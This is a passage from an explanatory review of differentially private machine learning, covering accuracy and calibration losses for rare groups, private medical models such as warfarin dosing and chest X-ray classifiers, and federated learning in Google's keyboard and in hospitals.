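Xu and colleagues report that this cut the loss on the eights to 4.3 points and kept the difference between men's and women's losses below 2 points in all four census tests. They also tried a simpler method, which weights each record according to its group's size. This made both groups lose 15 points on digits and changed nothing on Adult.

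The method needs a group label for every training record. Hospitals may not hold such labels, and the law may forbid collecting them. The counting step is also unreliable. In the digit test, a batch contained two or three eights on average, while the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8, so the count from a single batch gives almost no information about the rare group. When Esipova and colleagues ran the method on similar data, the eights lost 25 points of accuracy instead of 4.

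### Repairs without group labels

Esipova and colleagues adapted Bu and colleagues' global clipping, which largely preserves the direction of the step but discards any gradient above its second limit, Z. The discarded gradients often come from rare groups, so the new version shortens them to C instead. It also adjusts Z during training, lowering it a little at each step unless too many gradients are near or above it, according to a noisy count. The count uses a negligible part of the privacy budget.

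The table shows accuracy on digits (ε ≈ 5.9) and on identifying gender in celebrity photos (ε ≈ 2.5). In the photos, people wearing glasses were the rare group.

| Method | Group labels? | Twos | Eights | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | no | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Group-specific clipping | yes | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
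| Global clipping | no | 90.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Global adaptive scaling | no | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Global adaptive scaling did best for every group, but privacy still cut accuracy by 19 points on the eights and only 6 on the twos. Demelius and colleagues later compared the method with DP-SGD, using the best settings for each. Global adaptive scaling narrowed the accuracy gap on the digits and the celebrity photos but on none of the four tabular datasets. It seldom made things worse, so it is a reasonable default, though it does not eliminate the gap.

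Methods that adjust the clipping limit automatically can also hurt minority groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. An algorithm estimates the average of a dataset in which 60% of the values are near 0 and 40% are near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. It lowers the limit whenever fewer than half of the records pull harder than the limit allows. Once the estimate drifts towards 0, the majority pulls only weakly, so just 40% of the records exceed the limit and it keeps shrinking. Eventually every record pulls equally hard, the larger group outweighs the smaller one, and the estimate ends at 0.

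They prevent this by setting a floor below which the limit can't fall. On a set of digits with few eights and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photos, the floor raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points compared with the same method without a floor, and by 5 points compared with a well-chosen fixed limit. The method needs no group labels, and a floor of 0.1 came close to the best result in every test. Fashion-MNIST has equal numbers of each item, so the floor there helped classes that were hard to tell apart, such as shirts and coats, rather than rare ones. On that data, weakening the privacy guarantee didn't always help the worst class, because with less noise the model sometimes improved on the easy classes but not on the hard ones.

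### Larger batches and more data

Training on a larger scale helps with noise more than with clipping. In the example with ten minority patients per 1,000, if the hospital uses batches of 10,000 and raises σ by a factor of about 3.2 to keep ε the same, the noise falls from 10% to about 3% of the minority's strongest pull. The minority's share of the total pull stays at 1%, compared with 2.9% without clipping.

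Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between digits, but they kept σ fixed, so ε also rose. Most group comparisons since have used batches of 512 or fewer, which are too small to suit private training. They probably overstate the harm from a well-resourced run, but they don't show by how much.

### Confidence by group

Researchers who study these gaps usually measure accuracy but not calibration. However, the losses that Esipova and colleagues report give some information about confidence. If they used the standard logarithmic loss, a calibrated model's loss can't be higher than that of an equally accurate model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence for every photo. The last column shows this upper limit for the celebrity photos.

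| Method and group | Accuracy | Loss | Highest loss if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, glasses | 89.7% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| DP-SGD, no glasses | 86.5% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DP-SGD, glasses | 74.0% | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Global adaptive scaling, no glasses | 94.2% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Global adaptive scaling, glasses | 84.5% | 0.45 | 0.43 |

With DP-SGD, the loss exceeded the limit for both groups, but by far more for the rare group, which means that the model was often wrong with high confidence about people wearing glasses. Global adaptive scaling brought the loss down almost to the limit for the rare group and below it for the common one. A loss below the limit doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. On the digits, DP-SGD's loss for the eights was 2.56, worse than the 2.30 a model would get by giving each of the ten digits a 10% probability.

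For a patient from a small group, a model's overconfidence may matter more than its lost accuracy. A model that is right 74% of the time still helps a doctor decide whether to order another test if it reports about 74% confidence, but not if it reports near certainty every time.

### Subgroups within groups

Comparing men with women, or one race with another, can hide larger differences inside each group. Suleymanov and colleagues divided people into four subgroups by a protected attribute and their true outcome. They compared ordinary random forests, in which many decision trees vote, with differentially private ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points. "Favourable" means the outcome that fairness researchers treat as desirable in each dataset. The advantaged group is white people in the two race comparisons and people aged 25 or over in the bank data.

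| Data | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| COMPAS, rearrest (race) | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| MEPS, medical care (race) | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |

In each dataset, privacy made predictions slightly or moderately better for people with one outcome and much worse for people with the other, regardless of their protected group. The private forests seem to have favoured one answer for nearly everybody, much as the private model did on Adult. If both outcomes were equally common in the rearrest data, accuracy would fall by about 9 points for the disadvantaged group and 11 for the advantaged one. An auditor comparing races would see a gap of 3 points and miss the losses of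 30 and 37 points.

In another set of runs on the bank data, accuracy fell to below 5% for people with the favourable outcome. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that fairness scores often improved at the same time, because the model came to serve the groups equally badly.

They reused the settings from ordinary training for the private models and used batches of 64 for the private neural networks, which gave similar results. Better settings might have reduced these losses considerably. They also tested methods designed to make models fairer, such as giving more weight to under-represented people. None of these methods reliably protected the weak subgroups once they added privacy. Reweighting preserved accuracy best for people with unfavourable outcomes, and a method that enforces fairness during training usually caused the largest drops for people with favourable ones.

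Developers face a similar problem when they publish *synthetic data*, artificial records generated from noisy statistics about real people, instead of a model. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares ways of producing such data. Modelling each group separately generally reduced the gap between groups, but under strong privacy it harmed the minority when the groups differed in size. Privacy had no visible effect on a simpler method called MST, whose approximations seemed to cause most of the error. Another method, AIM, had a larger gap under weaker privacy (ε = 10 and 100) than under strong privacy, because a feature of the algorithm made it stop too early.

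The October 2026 review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends that developers publish accuracy for each subgroup and each site alongside ε. This reporting matters more because small groups also face the greatest privacy risks without private training. *SoK* (2023), a survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, describes higher privacy risks for minorities, and Suleymanov and colleagues found that attackers could most easily tell whether someone was in an ordinary model's training data when that person belonged to a small subgroup. Private training usually reduced the attacks' success to near chance. In the rearrest data, however, one under-represented subgroup remained exposed at ε = 5 with every fairness method Suleymanov and colleagues tried, while its accuracy fell by as much as 49 points.

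## Private models that advise on medical care

In medicine, researchers can estimate the harm done when a model loses accuracy, whereas a lost point of accuracy on census records or photographs of digits harms nobody directly. The clearest case is warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because the model's advice is a dose for one person. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding.

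### Strokes, bleeding and deaths under private dosing

Doctors have usually started everyone on the same dose of the blood thinner warfarin and adjusted it over weeks of blood tests. A model can instead predict each patient's dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and two genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained such models on 2,644 patients, both without differential privacy and with it at ε = 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100. They then simulated a clinical trial with patients sampled from a separate group of 853.

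1. Each simulated patient started on a fixed 10 mg a day, on a dose from the ordinary model or on a dose from a private model.
2. Equations for how the body absorbs warfarin and responds to it predicted how quickly the patient's blood would clot.
3. From the third day, simulated clinic visits measured clotting and adjusted the dose by standard rules, until day 90.
4. Published risk figures turned each day's clotting level into a chance of stroke, bleeding and death, which the researchers added up.

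Up to ε = 5, the private models were generally more dangerous than giving everybody the same dose, and the risk of a bad outcome rose by as much as 26%. If 10 in every 1,000 patients on the fixed dose had a stroke within 90 days, a 26% rise would mean two or three more. At ε = 20 and above, the private models lowered the risk of stroke and death, as the ordinary model did, but privacy budgets that large offer little formal protection.

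The model affected the prescribing rules only in the first week. From day 8, the same rules applied to everyone, so the extra risk came from a few badly chosen early doses and their after-effects. A patient who followed the model's advice without blood tests would not have bad doses corrected in this way.

Comparing a private model with a fixed dose matters more for the patient than the usual comparison with a non-private model. A fixed dose uses nobody's data, so there is no reason to use a private model that does worse.

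Fredrikson and colleagues also tested how well the privacy guarantee protected the patients in the data. In an attack called model inversion, someone who knows a patient's warfarin dose and background uses the dosing model to infer the patient's genes. With a model at a large ε, the attack correctly predicted one gene, VKORC1, up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing from how common the gene's variants are. At ε ≤ 1, the attack could not predict the gene accurately. But the values of ε that stopped the attack also made the doses unsafe, so they concluded that no ε was suitable for this task.

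### A better method on the same patients

That conclusion depended on the training method. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018) used the same patients and a simpler technique called output perturbation. It fits the dosing formula with a penalty on large coefficients, then adds noise once, to the finished coefficients. The penalty limits how much any one patient can change the formula, so hiding that patient takes less noise. Wu and colleagues set the penalty strength to about √(features ÷ (patients × ε)), which they can calculate without using patient records.

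With this method, the model at ε = 0.1 was almost as accurate as an ordinary one. The earlier method needed ε of at least 5 to do comparably well, and its simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were much higher. The table compares the two methods at ε = 0.2.

| Method | Mean squared error of the dose | Attack guesses the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 22.57 | 35% |
| Output perturbation | 1.82 | 45% |

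The second row comes from an idealised version, whose settings Wu and colleagues picked by searching the training data without counting the search towards ε. The version with settings fixed in advance had almost the same error, always within 0.1, so the improvement doesn't depend on the uncounted search.

More accurate advice also made the attack more successful. At ε = 0.2, the earlier method had protected the gene only because its model had learned almost nothing, and the attack did no better than guessing. Adding data helped the attack, just as improving the method did. At ε = 0.5, training on 90% of the available records instead of 10% cut the squared error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's success from 36% to 40%. Wu and colleagues argue that if an attack works on the best possible model, and works better the closer a model comes to it, then every improvement in a private method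 eventually helps the attacker.

The guarantee still holds, because differential privacy doesn't hide what is true of people in general. The attack relies mainly on the link between gene and dose, so it also works on patients whose records were never in the training data. A model that hadn't learned this link would prescribe badly. A hospital that wants to keep patients' genes secret has to control who sees their doses and who can use the model.

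Patients can also protect their privacy by withholding facts when they ask for a dose. *Patient-Driven Privacy Control through Generalized Distillation* (Celik, Lopez-Paz and McDaniel, 2016) studied this approach without differential privacy. A model built only on the facts patients were willing to give chose doses within a safety window around the standard model's dose for 83.2% of patients, compared with 96.1% for a model trained to imitate another model that had full information.

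### Predictions from hospital records

Predicting who will die in intensive care takes far more measurements than dosing warfarin, which needs only a short formula, and the outcome is rarer. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models with DP-SGD on 21,877 intensive care stays and on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

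They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. The table gives results for the simpler of their two models on each intensive care task and for a neural network on the X-rays.

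| Task | Ordinary | Very weak privacy (ε above 170,000) | Strong privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 82% | 76% | 60% (ε = 3.54) |
| Stay longer than three days | 69% | 66% | 60% (ε = 3.54) |
| Needing drugs to raise blood pressure | 90% | 87% | 77% (ε = 0.94) |
| 14 conditions on chest X-rays | 84% | 51% | 49% (ε = 0.84) |

A model that scores 60% at predicting deaths is of little use to a doctor. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that because few patients die, they fall in the long tail of the data, and private training discards much of what distinguishes them. This fits the first three rows, where performance fell most on the rarest outcome. It doesn't explain the X-ray result, where the model had already fallen to chance at ε = 174,000. Differential privacy places no real limit on what a model can reveal at that budget, so the training method must have caused the collapse.

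They also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training record helped or hurt the prediction for a given new patient, to see whose records shaped the private model. As privacy became stronger, Black patients' records lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for Black patients, and the records of larger groups dominated. Clipping and noise could both cause this.

The usual fairness measures did not detect the change. Performance gaps between ethnic groups did not widen significantly, probably because the private models performed poorly for everyone.

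Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested the claim that private models perform better when conditions change. They trained models on data from past years and tested them on data from the next, including a year after the hospital had replaced its records software. Stronger privacy did not generally improve performance, except in predicting death.

### Large sets of X-rays and CT scans

X-ray models can do much better than that collapse suggests. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained private models on two hospital collections. One had 193,311 chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled for eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the right lung. The other had 1,625 abdominal CT scans, about half from patients with pancreatic cancer. The X-ray model was first trained on another 210,652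 public chest X-rays, while the CT model was trained from scratch.

| Privacy budget | AUROC, X-rays (153,502 for training) | AUROC, CT scans (975 for training) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = ∞ | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| ε ≈ 8 | 87.4% | 99.3% |
| ε = 2.04 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| ε = 1.06 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| ε = 0.54 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| ε = 0.29 | 83.1% | 86.8% |

At ε ≈ 8, the CT model lost less than half a point, which could be chance. At the smallest privacy budget, it lost 13 points, twice as many as the X-ray model. The cancer was easy to detect on these scans, so a little noise hardly mattered, but 975 scans were too few to offset a lot of noise.

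Both privacy guarantees are somewhat weaker for patients than their ε values suggest. The X-ray guarantee covers single images, and the average patient had 4.3. The simplest accounting multiplies ε by the number of images, so 7.89 per image becomes about 34 for that patient, and 0.29 becomes about 1.2. The CT guarantee covers whole patients, but its allowance δ is 0.001, about one over the number of training scans and much higher than practitioners recommend.

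The private model tended to lose more performance on findings that the ordinary model recognised less well. At ε = 7.89, it lost 3.8 points on congestion and 1.6 on fluid around the right lung. Across the eight findings, the loss had almost no correlation with the number of cases the model had seen (0.06).

The results by age followed the same pattern. Only 2.8% of the training images came from patients under 30, yet the models did best on this group at every privacy budget. At ε = 0.29, performance fell by 5.2 points for patients under 30 and by 6.9 points for those aged 80 or over. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think that young people's X-rays are easier to read. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, or a pacemaker that covers part of a lung, and find it harder to cooperate while the image is taken. Performance fell slightly less for women, who made up a third of the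 training set, than for men.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training largely did not increase discrimination by age or sex. That conclusion is reasonable for this dataset at moderate privacy budgets, but in the CT data, small differences between age groups grew when ε was about 1 or less.

### The starting point matters most

The X-ray model from 2024 did well partly because it had already been trained on chest X-rays. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They used 591,884 X-rays from five collections in four countries and trained models to recognise normal images and four conditions, including pneumonia. They started each model from one of five sets of parameters and trained it either without a privacy guarantee or with ε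 of at most 1, 3, 6 or 9. The table shows the results averaged over the five collections.

| Starting point | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, ε ≤ 1 | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9% | 52.1% | 0.305 | 0.058 |
| Labelled everyday photos | 84.6% | 66.8% | 0.167 | 0.075 |
| Unlabelled web images | 85.7% | 73.2% | 0.163 | 0.087 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 82.1% | 0.172 | 0.084 |
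| Chest X-rays, with private pre-training | 84.4% | 77.2% | 0.160 | 0.089 |

Without privacy, the choice of pre-trained model hardly mattered. At ε ≤ 1, models pre-trained on chest X-rays scored 15 points higher than models pre-trained on everyday photos. One of the five collections is the NIH set on which the model of Suriyakumar and colleagues fell to 49%. On those images at ε ≤ 1, the new models scored 59% when pre-trained on everyday photos and 74% when pre-trained on chest X-rays. The two studies looked for different findings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the long tail was not the main cause of the earlier model's drop.

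Part of the 15 points may come from a difference in learning rate. With privacy on, the two models pretrained on chest X-rays used half the learning rate of the others, and nobody ran them at the rate the others used.

For models pretrained on chest X-rays, weakening the privacy guarantee from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9 raised the average AUROC by only one point, leaving it four points below ordinary training. All the runs used batches of about 128 images, which are small for private training, so a better training setup might raise AUROC more than weakening the guarantee did.

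One training change that did help was LoRA, which freezes a model and trains only small added parts. It cut the number of parameters that receive noise from 49.5 million to 2.2 million. At ε ≤ 1, it roughly halved the performance loss on both datasets where Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried it. On one, the private model reached 92.5%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary training.

The best starting point came from pre-training on 153,255 X-rays of emergency patients, who got no privacy guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues objected to the same problem with web text. Pre-training on these X-rays with differential privacy, at ε = 7.93 per image, protects those patients too. It lowered performance by about five more points, but at ε ≤ 1 the result still beat pre-training on either kind of everyday image on all five collections.

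### Why the private X-ray models looked better calibrated

In the table's last two columns, every private model had a lower expected calibration error than its ordinary counterpart. This seems to contradict the finding by Zhang and colleagues that private training worsens calibration. The ordinary models probably had a flaw that private training happened to reduce.

Most X-rays don't show any given condition, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues gave the ones that do extra weight in training. If one image in ten shows pneumonia, each of those images counts nine times. Consider patients with a true 10% chance of pneumonia. In the terms of the heart failure example, the upward and downward pushes on the model's probability p balance when

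0.1 × 9 × (1 − p) = 0.9 × p

which gives p = 50%. The weighting helps the model notice rare conditions, but its stated probability is five times too high. Now limit every push to 1. The upward pushes from pneumonia cases hit the limit, and the balance becomes

0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × p

so p is 11%, almost the true figure. Clipping cancelled most of the weighting. Real training clips the whole gradient and not this single push, and nobody has tested this explanation on these models, but it would account for the pattern. A developer could also correct the ordinary model's probabilities after training, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report no such correction for either kind of model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that privacy improves calibration.

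The model with the lowest calibration error under privacy guarantees had started from random parameters and was nearly useless. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues recommend reporting any calibration figure together with a measure of how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

### Age, sex and an unfamiliar hospital

The same X-ray models' performance varied more by age than by sex. At ε ≤ 1, the average gap between men and women was under two points for every starting point. The gap between the best and worst age bands was 3.6 to 7.2 points, and the models usually performed worst for people aged 70 or over.

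Privacy widened the age gap only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.4 points, for the model first trained on chest X-rays. Its worst-served group lost 5.9 points, compared with 5.1 for patients overall. When the model was first trained on everyday photos instead, the worst-served group lost 17.7 points, and the age gap narrowed because the model performed poorly at every age. The datasets didn't record race, and one lacked the age of most patients.

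To test the models on an unfamiliar hospital, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, for each collection in turn. At ε ≤ 1, the model pre-trained on chest X-rays averaged 76.5%, compared with 82.1% when it was trained and tested on the same collection. Pre-trained models without privacy guarantees averaged between 78.5% and 80.3% on unfamiliar hospitals. Privacy therefore lowered this model's average by at most about four points in an unfamiliar hospital, compared with five in a familiar one, because the models without privacy guarantees also did worse in unfamiliar hospitals.

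Pre-training on chest X-rays lost its advantage on one dataset, which came mainly from intensive care. The pre-training X-rays came from an emergency department. A hospital should therefore check that both the patients and the images used in pre-training resemble its own.

### What decides the size of the loss

In medicine, the reported losses from making a model private range from almost nothing to nearly everything the model had learned. Mohammadi and colleagues list many of these losses in a review of 74 studies.

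| Data | Ordinary | ε of 3 or less | ε of about 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tables (AUROC) | about 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% |
| Networks built from medical images (AUROC) | 98% | 95% (ε = 1) | 97% |
| Photos of skin conditions (accuracy) | 69% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61% |
| Microscope images of tissue (accuracy) | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% |

The models in the first two rows had the same starting score and the same privacy budget, but one lost 28 points and the other lost 3. They differ in both method and data. The second was trained using DP-SGD with tight accounting. The first was trained using other kinds of noise, and its privacy loss was calculated by adding up the ε of each step, which calls for more noise than necessary. In the last row, the model with the stronger guarantee was more accurate, so differences between runs or settings must have outweighed the effect of the budget.

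Models trained on few records tend to lose the most. In the 2026 study, the smallest collection had 12,000 training images and the others had 78,000 to 138,000. When the models were first trained on everyday photos, those then trained on the smallest collection lost 29 points at ε ≤ 1, and the others lost 13 to 17. A small hospital has few ways to add records, though it can train a model jointly with other hospitals.

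Pre-training can make up for a shortage of data. Models pre-trained on chest X-rays lost only 3.8 points on the same small collection, the least of the five, because they already recognised the conditions and had little left to learn. Suriyakumar and colleagues concluded that larger datasets don't help, but they compared X-rays with intensive care records, which differ in much more than size.

Private training reduces performance most for patients whose images are hard to read. Noise that hides a faint sign of congestion still leaves an obvious tumour detectable, and performance falls more on an older person's crowded X-ray than on a young person's clear one. The privacy budget matters most when data are scarce. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 0.29 lowered performance by 12 points on the smaller CT dataset and by 4 points on the X-rays.

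There is little evidence on which patients private training harms most, or on whether private models' stated confidence can be trusted. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 5 of the 74 studies they reviewed examined subgroups under privacy, and one of those was about generating artificial records. In one study of speech disorders, private training hurt some age groups much more than others. Mohammadi and colleagues do not count the studies that report calibration, but they tabulate 29 comparisons of private and ordinary models. Two of these use a measure that reflects calibration, and the private model did worse in both. The other 27 use measures such as accuracy, AUROC or image quality, which don't show whether a patient should believe a stated risk.

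### Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients

A five-point loss of AUROC is hard for a patient to interpret, but the 2026 study also reports how many sick and healthy people the models classified correctly, so the loss can be roughly converted into numbers of people. The conversion assumes that 1,000 people have a chest X-ray, that 100 of them have a given condition, and that nobody checks the model's answer. It also assumes that the model performs at the study's average over all five labels and all five collections, with the cut-offs the researchers chose to balance missed cases and false alarms.

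| Starting point and training | Missed, of 100 with the condition | False alarms, of 900 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 19 | 197 |
| Chest X-rays, ε ≤ 1 | 22 | 251 |
| Everyday photos, ordinary | 21 | 221 |
| Everyday photos, ε ≤ 1 | 33 | 368 |

Strong privacy leads to about three more missed diagnoses and 54 more false alarms per 1,000 patients when the model has the better starting point. When it starts from everyday photos, the increases are 12 missed diagnoses and nearly 150 false alarms. If the condition were half as common, the extra missed diagnoses would halve and the extra false alarms would rise slightly.

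A hospital could lower the cut-off to bring the private model's missed diagnoses back down to 19, but the model would then raise more than 251 false alarms. Each could mean another scan or a wasted appointment for someone who is well. Many doctors would accept that trade-off for a condition such as pneumonia, where a missed case can be fatal.

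## Federated models trained across phones and hospitals

Federated learning lets a hospital with few patients train a model jointly with other hospitals without moving any records. Google uses it to improve its phone keyboard from what people type. The participating phones or hospitals are called clients. They all get the same model although their data differ, sometimes a lot, and this affects the model's accuracy and confidence even before anyone adds noise to protect privacy.

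### One round of training

The usual method is federated averaging. Suppose three phones are training a model with a single parameter, now at 2.0, and the clipping limit C is 0.5.

1. The server sends the current model to the phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own text for one or more passes. The parameter ends up at 2.6, 2.3 and 1.0, so the three updates are +0.6, +0.3 and −1.0.
3. Each phone clips its update to length C, which gives +0.5, +0.3 and −0.5.
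4. The phones send the clipped updates in a form that lets the server read only their sum, +0.3.
5. The server adds noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to the sum, divides by three and moves the parameter.

Step 4 is secure aggregation. Phones 1 and 2 agree on a random number, say 41, which phone 1 adds and phone 2 subtracts. Phones 2 and 3 do the same with 17. The server receives 41.5, −23.7 and −17.5. It learns nothing from any one of these numbers, but it can add them to get 0.3. The sum and the finished model can still leak information, so the noise is needed as well.

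The third phone's data produced a large downward update. Without clipping, the parameter would have fallen slightly, but clipping halves that phone's influence, and the parameter rises by 0.1 instead. With σ = 1, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than this change, so private federated learning needs thousands of clients in each round.

### Protecting a user instead of a record

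DP-SGD clips each record's gradient, while step 3 clips everything a person contributed in that round. This gives user-level privacy, which hides whether someone took part at all. The protection is the same whether a person typed one message or 100.

This is stricter because the noise now depends on the number of people, not the number of messages. If a million people contribute 100 messages each, the relevant count falls from 100 million to one million. For the same ε and number of steps, the rough formula for noise in private training then gives about 100 times as much noise relative to the clipping limit.

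Hiding a whole client is impractical when the clients are hospitals. With 20 hospitals and σ = 1, the noise on each parameter's average would be C ÷ 20. Hospitals therefore usually protect single records or patients, and each can run DP-SGD on its own data before sending anything. If each hospital adds enough noise to protect its patients even from the server, the total noise is about 4.5 (√20) times what a trusted server would need to add.

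### Google's keyboard

*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) described how Google added formal privacy guarantees to federated learning, which it had introduced in 2017. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that every neural network that predicts the next word in Google's keyboard, Gboard, had a formal differential privacy guarantee. These models are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

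DP-SGD's usual privacy accounting doesn't work for phones because it assumes that the server picks participants at random, while a phone joins only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection. Google instead uses a method called DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of all updates, with each round's noise partly canceling the noise from earlier rounds. The privacy guarantee depends on how often one phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, so a timer on each phone keeps it from rejoining for two to six days.

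Training on more phones per round allows more privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared a run with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to one with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both runs had the same noise in the average and roughly the same final accuracy, but the larger run used 13 times as much noise to mask each phone's contribution.

The table shows live user tests of six next-word models, each compared with the model Google had previously deployed. The team stated the guarantees on another scale, zCDP, where smaller also means stronger. The last column converts them to ε with the standard formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)), where ρ is the zCDP figure and δ is 10⁻¹⁰. The true ε values are somewhat lower.

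| Keyboard | Devices (millions) | Previous model | Accuracy | Suggestions picked | ε, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 | word-sequence counts | +12.49% | +8.28% | 7.1 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 | word-sequence counts | +7.82% | +3.99% | 15.0 |
| Indian English | 7.7 | neural, no privacy | +0.40% | +0.19% | 11.4 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 16.6 | neural, no privacy | +0.29% | +0.18% | 6.9 |
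| American English | 13 | neural, no privacy | +0.11% | −0.39% | 12.3 |
| American English, secure aggregation | 15 | neural, no privacy | +0.15% | −0.30% | 5.0 |

The large gains are over a much older kind of model. Private models were about as good as the non-private neural networks they replaced. This is the strongest evidence from a real product that user-level privacy need not lower average accuracy. But Google first trained the private models on public web pages, which may have made up for some of the loss from noise. Seven further models, which re-rank words as people type, have published ε values between 5.13 and 9.56. With these models, people typed 0.3% to 0.8% more words per minute and corrected 0.7% to 2% fewer words.

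Small languages tend to get weaker guarantees because each phone takes part in training more often. Portugal has under a million devices, so each phone could take part again after 54 rounds, up to eight times in total. Brazil has 20 times as many devices, and each phone took part at most three times in a run almost seven times as long.

The guarantee has limits that ε doesn't show. It applies per device, so someone with a phone and a tablet counts as two units. It doesn't cover a modest amount of tuning on private data. Only two models in the report, those for American English and Spanish in Spain, used secure aggregation, which was notably slower. For the others, Google's server briefly handled individual updates before adding noise.

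The tests measured accuracy and typing speed but not calibration, although the keyboard offers longer completions only when the model's confidence is high. After 1,240 rounds of training, the keyboard offered completions 4.2% more often with the new Spanish model than with the previous one. After 1,900 rounds it offered them 9.5% more often, though next-word accuracy had hardly changed. That is an improvement if users accepted the same share of the completions, and a sign of growing overconfidence if they accepted a smaller share.

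Google has since moved towards synthetic text. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2024) used large public models to rewrite and generate pre-training text that resembles phone typing. Models pre-trained on it predicted real users' next words 19% and 23% more accurately, in relative terms, than one pre-trained on a standard public dataset. Google also generates pairs of faulty and corrected sentences for the keyboard's proofreading feature, which runs on a large language model. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes how Google uses scores from a small privacy-preserving model on the phone to help decide which pairs should count most.

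### Hospitals

In the EXAM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, 20 institutions jointly trained a model that used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The shared model's average AUROC was above 92%, about 16% higher than the average for models trained at a single site. The study protected patients mainly by keeping records at each site, and its headline results, unlike Google's, have no ε.

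Formal guarantees are more common in smaller experiments, but researchers often report them incompletely. Mohammadi and colleagues list 29 medical studies that used DP-SGD, nine of them federated. For five of those nine, they could not find which method the researchers used to add up the privacy loss, and nobody can check a stated ε without it.

Accuracy losses in federated medical studies also vary. Accuracy fell from 88% to 78% at ε = 5.6 in one study of brain scans, and from 99% to about 90% at ε = 0.3 in one of chest X-rays. Both studies compared a private model with a non-private one, not with a private model trained on pooled data, so they don't isolate the effect of federation.

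### Clients that do better alone

A shared model can be accurate on average and still work worse for some clients than a model they could have trained themselves. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) counted such clients in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*. They trained a next-word model on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round, and compared it for each user with a small model trained only on that user's posts.

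The last column shows the results after users adapted the shared model to their own posts. It covers the 79,097 users with enough ordinary text.

| How the server combined updates | Users better off with their own model | After local adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.22% | 0.04% |
| Average with clipping and noise | 21.16% | 1.85% |
| Median, to resist sabotage | 52.15% | 18.72% |

Clipping and noise more than doubled the number of users with no reason to take part, from 7,377 to 16,931. That weakens the argument that privacy protection brings in more data, since people also need a model that benefits them. Yu and colleagues did not state an ε, but their settings imply a noise multiplier of about 0.07, roughly a hundredth of Google's. These users therefore lost accuracy and got almost no formal protection. With more noise, the model didn't learn at all.

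Most of the users who did better alone wrote short, repetitive posts unlike anyone else's, in one case the same two words repeated. A model trained only on such posts predicts them easily, while the shared model, trained on everyone's posts, is less likely to. When the researchers removed these users and retrained, average accuracy on the remaining users stayed at 20.0%, so the others had gained almost nothing from their data.

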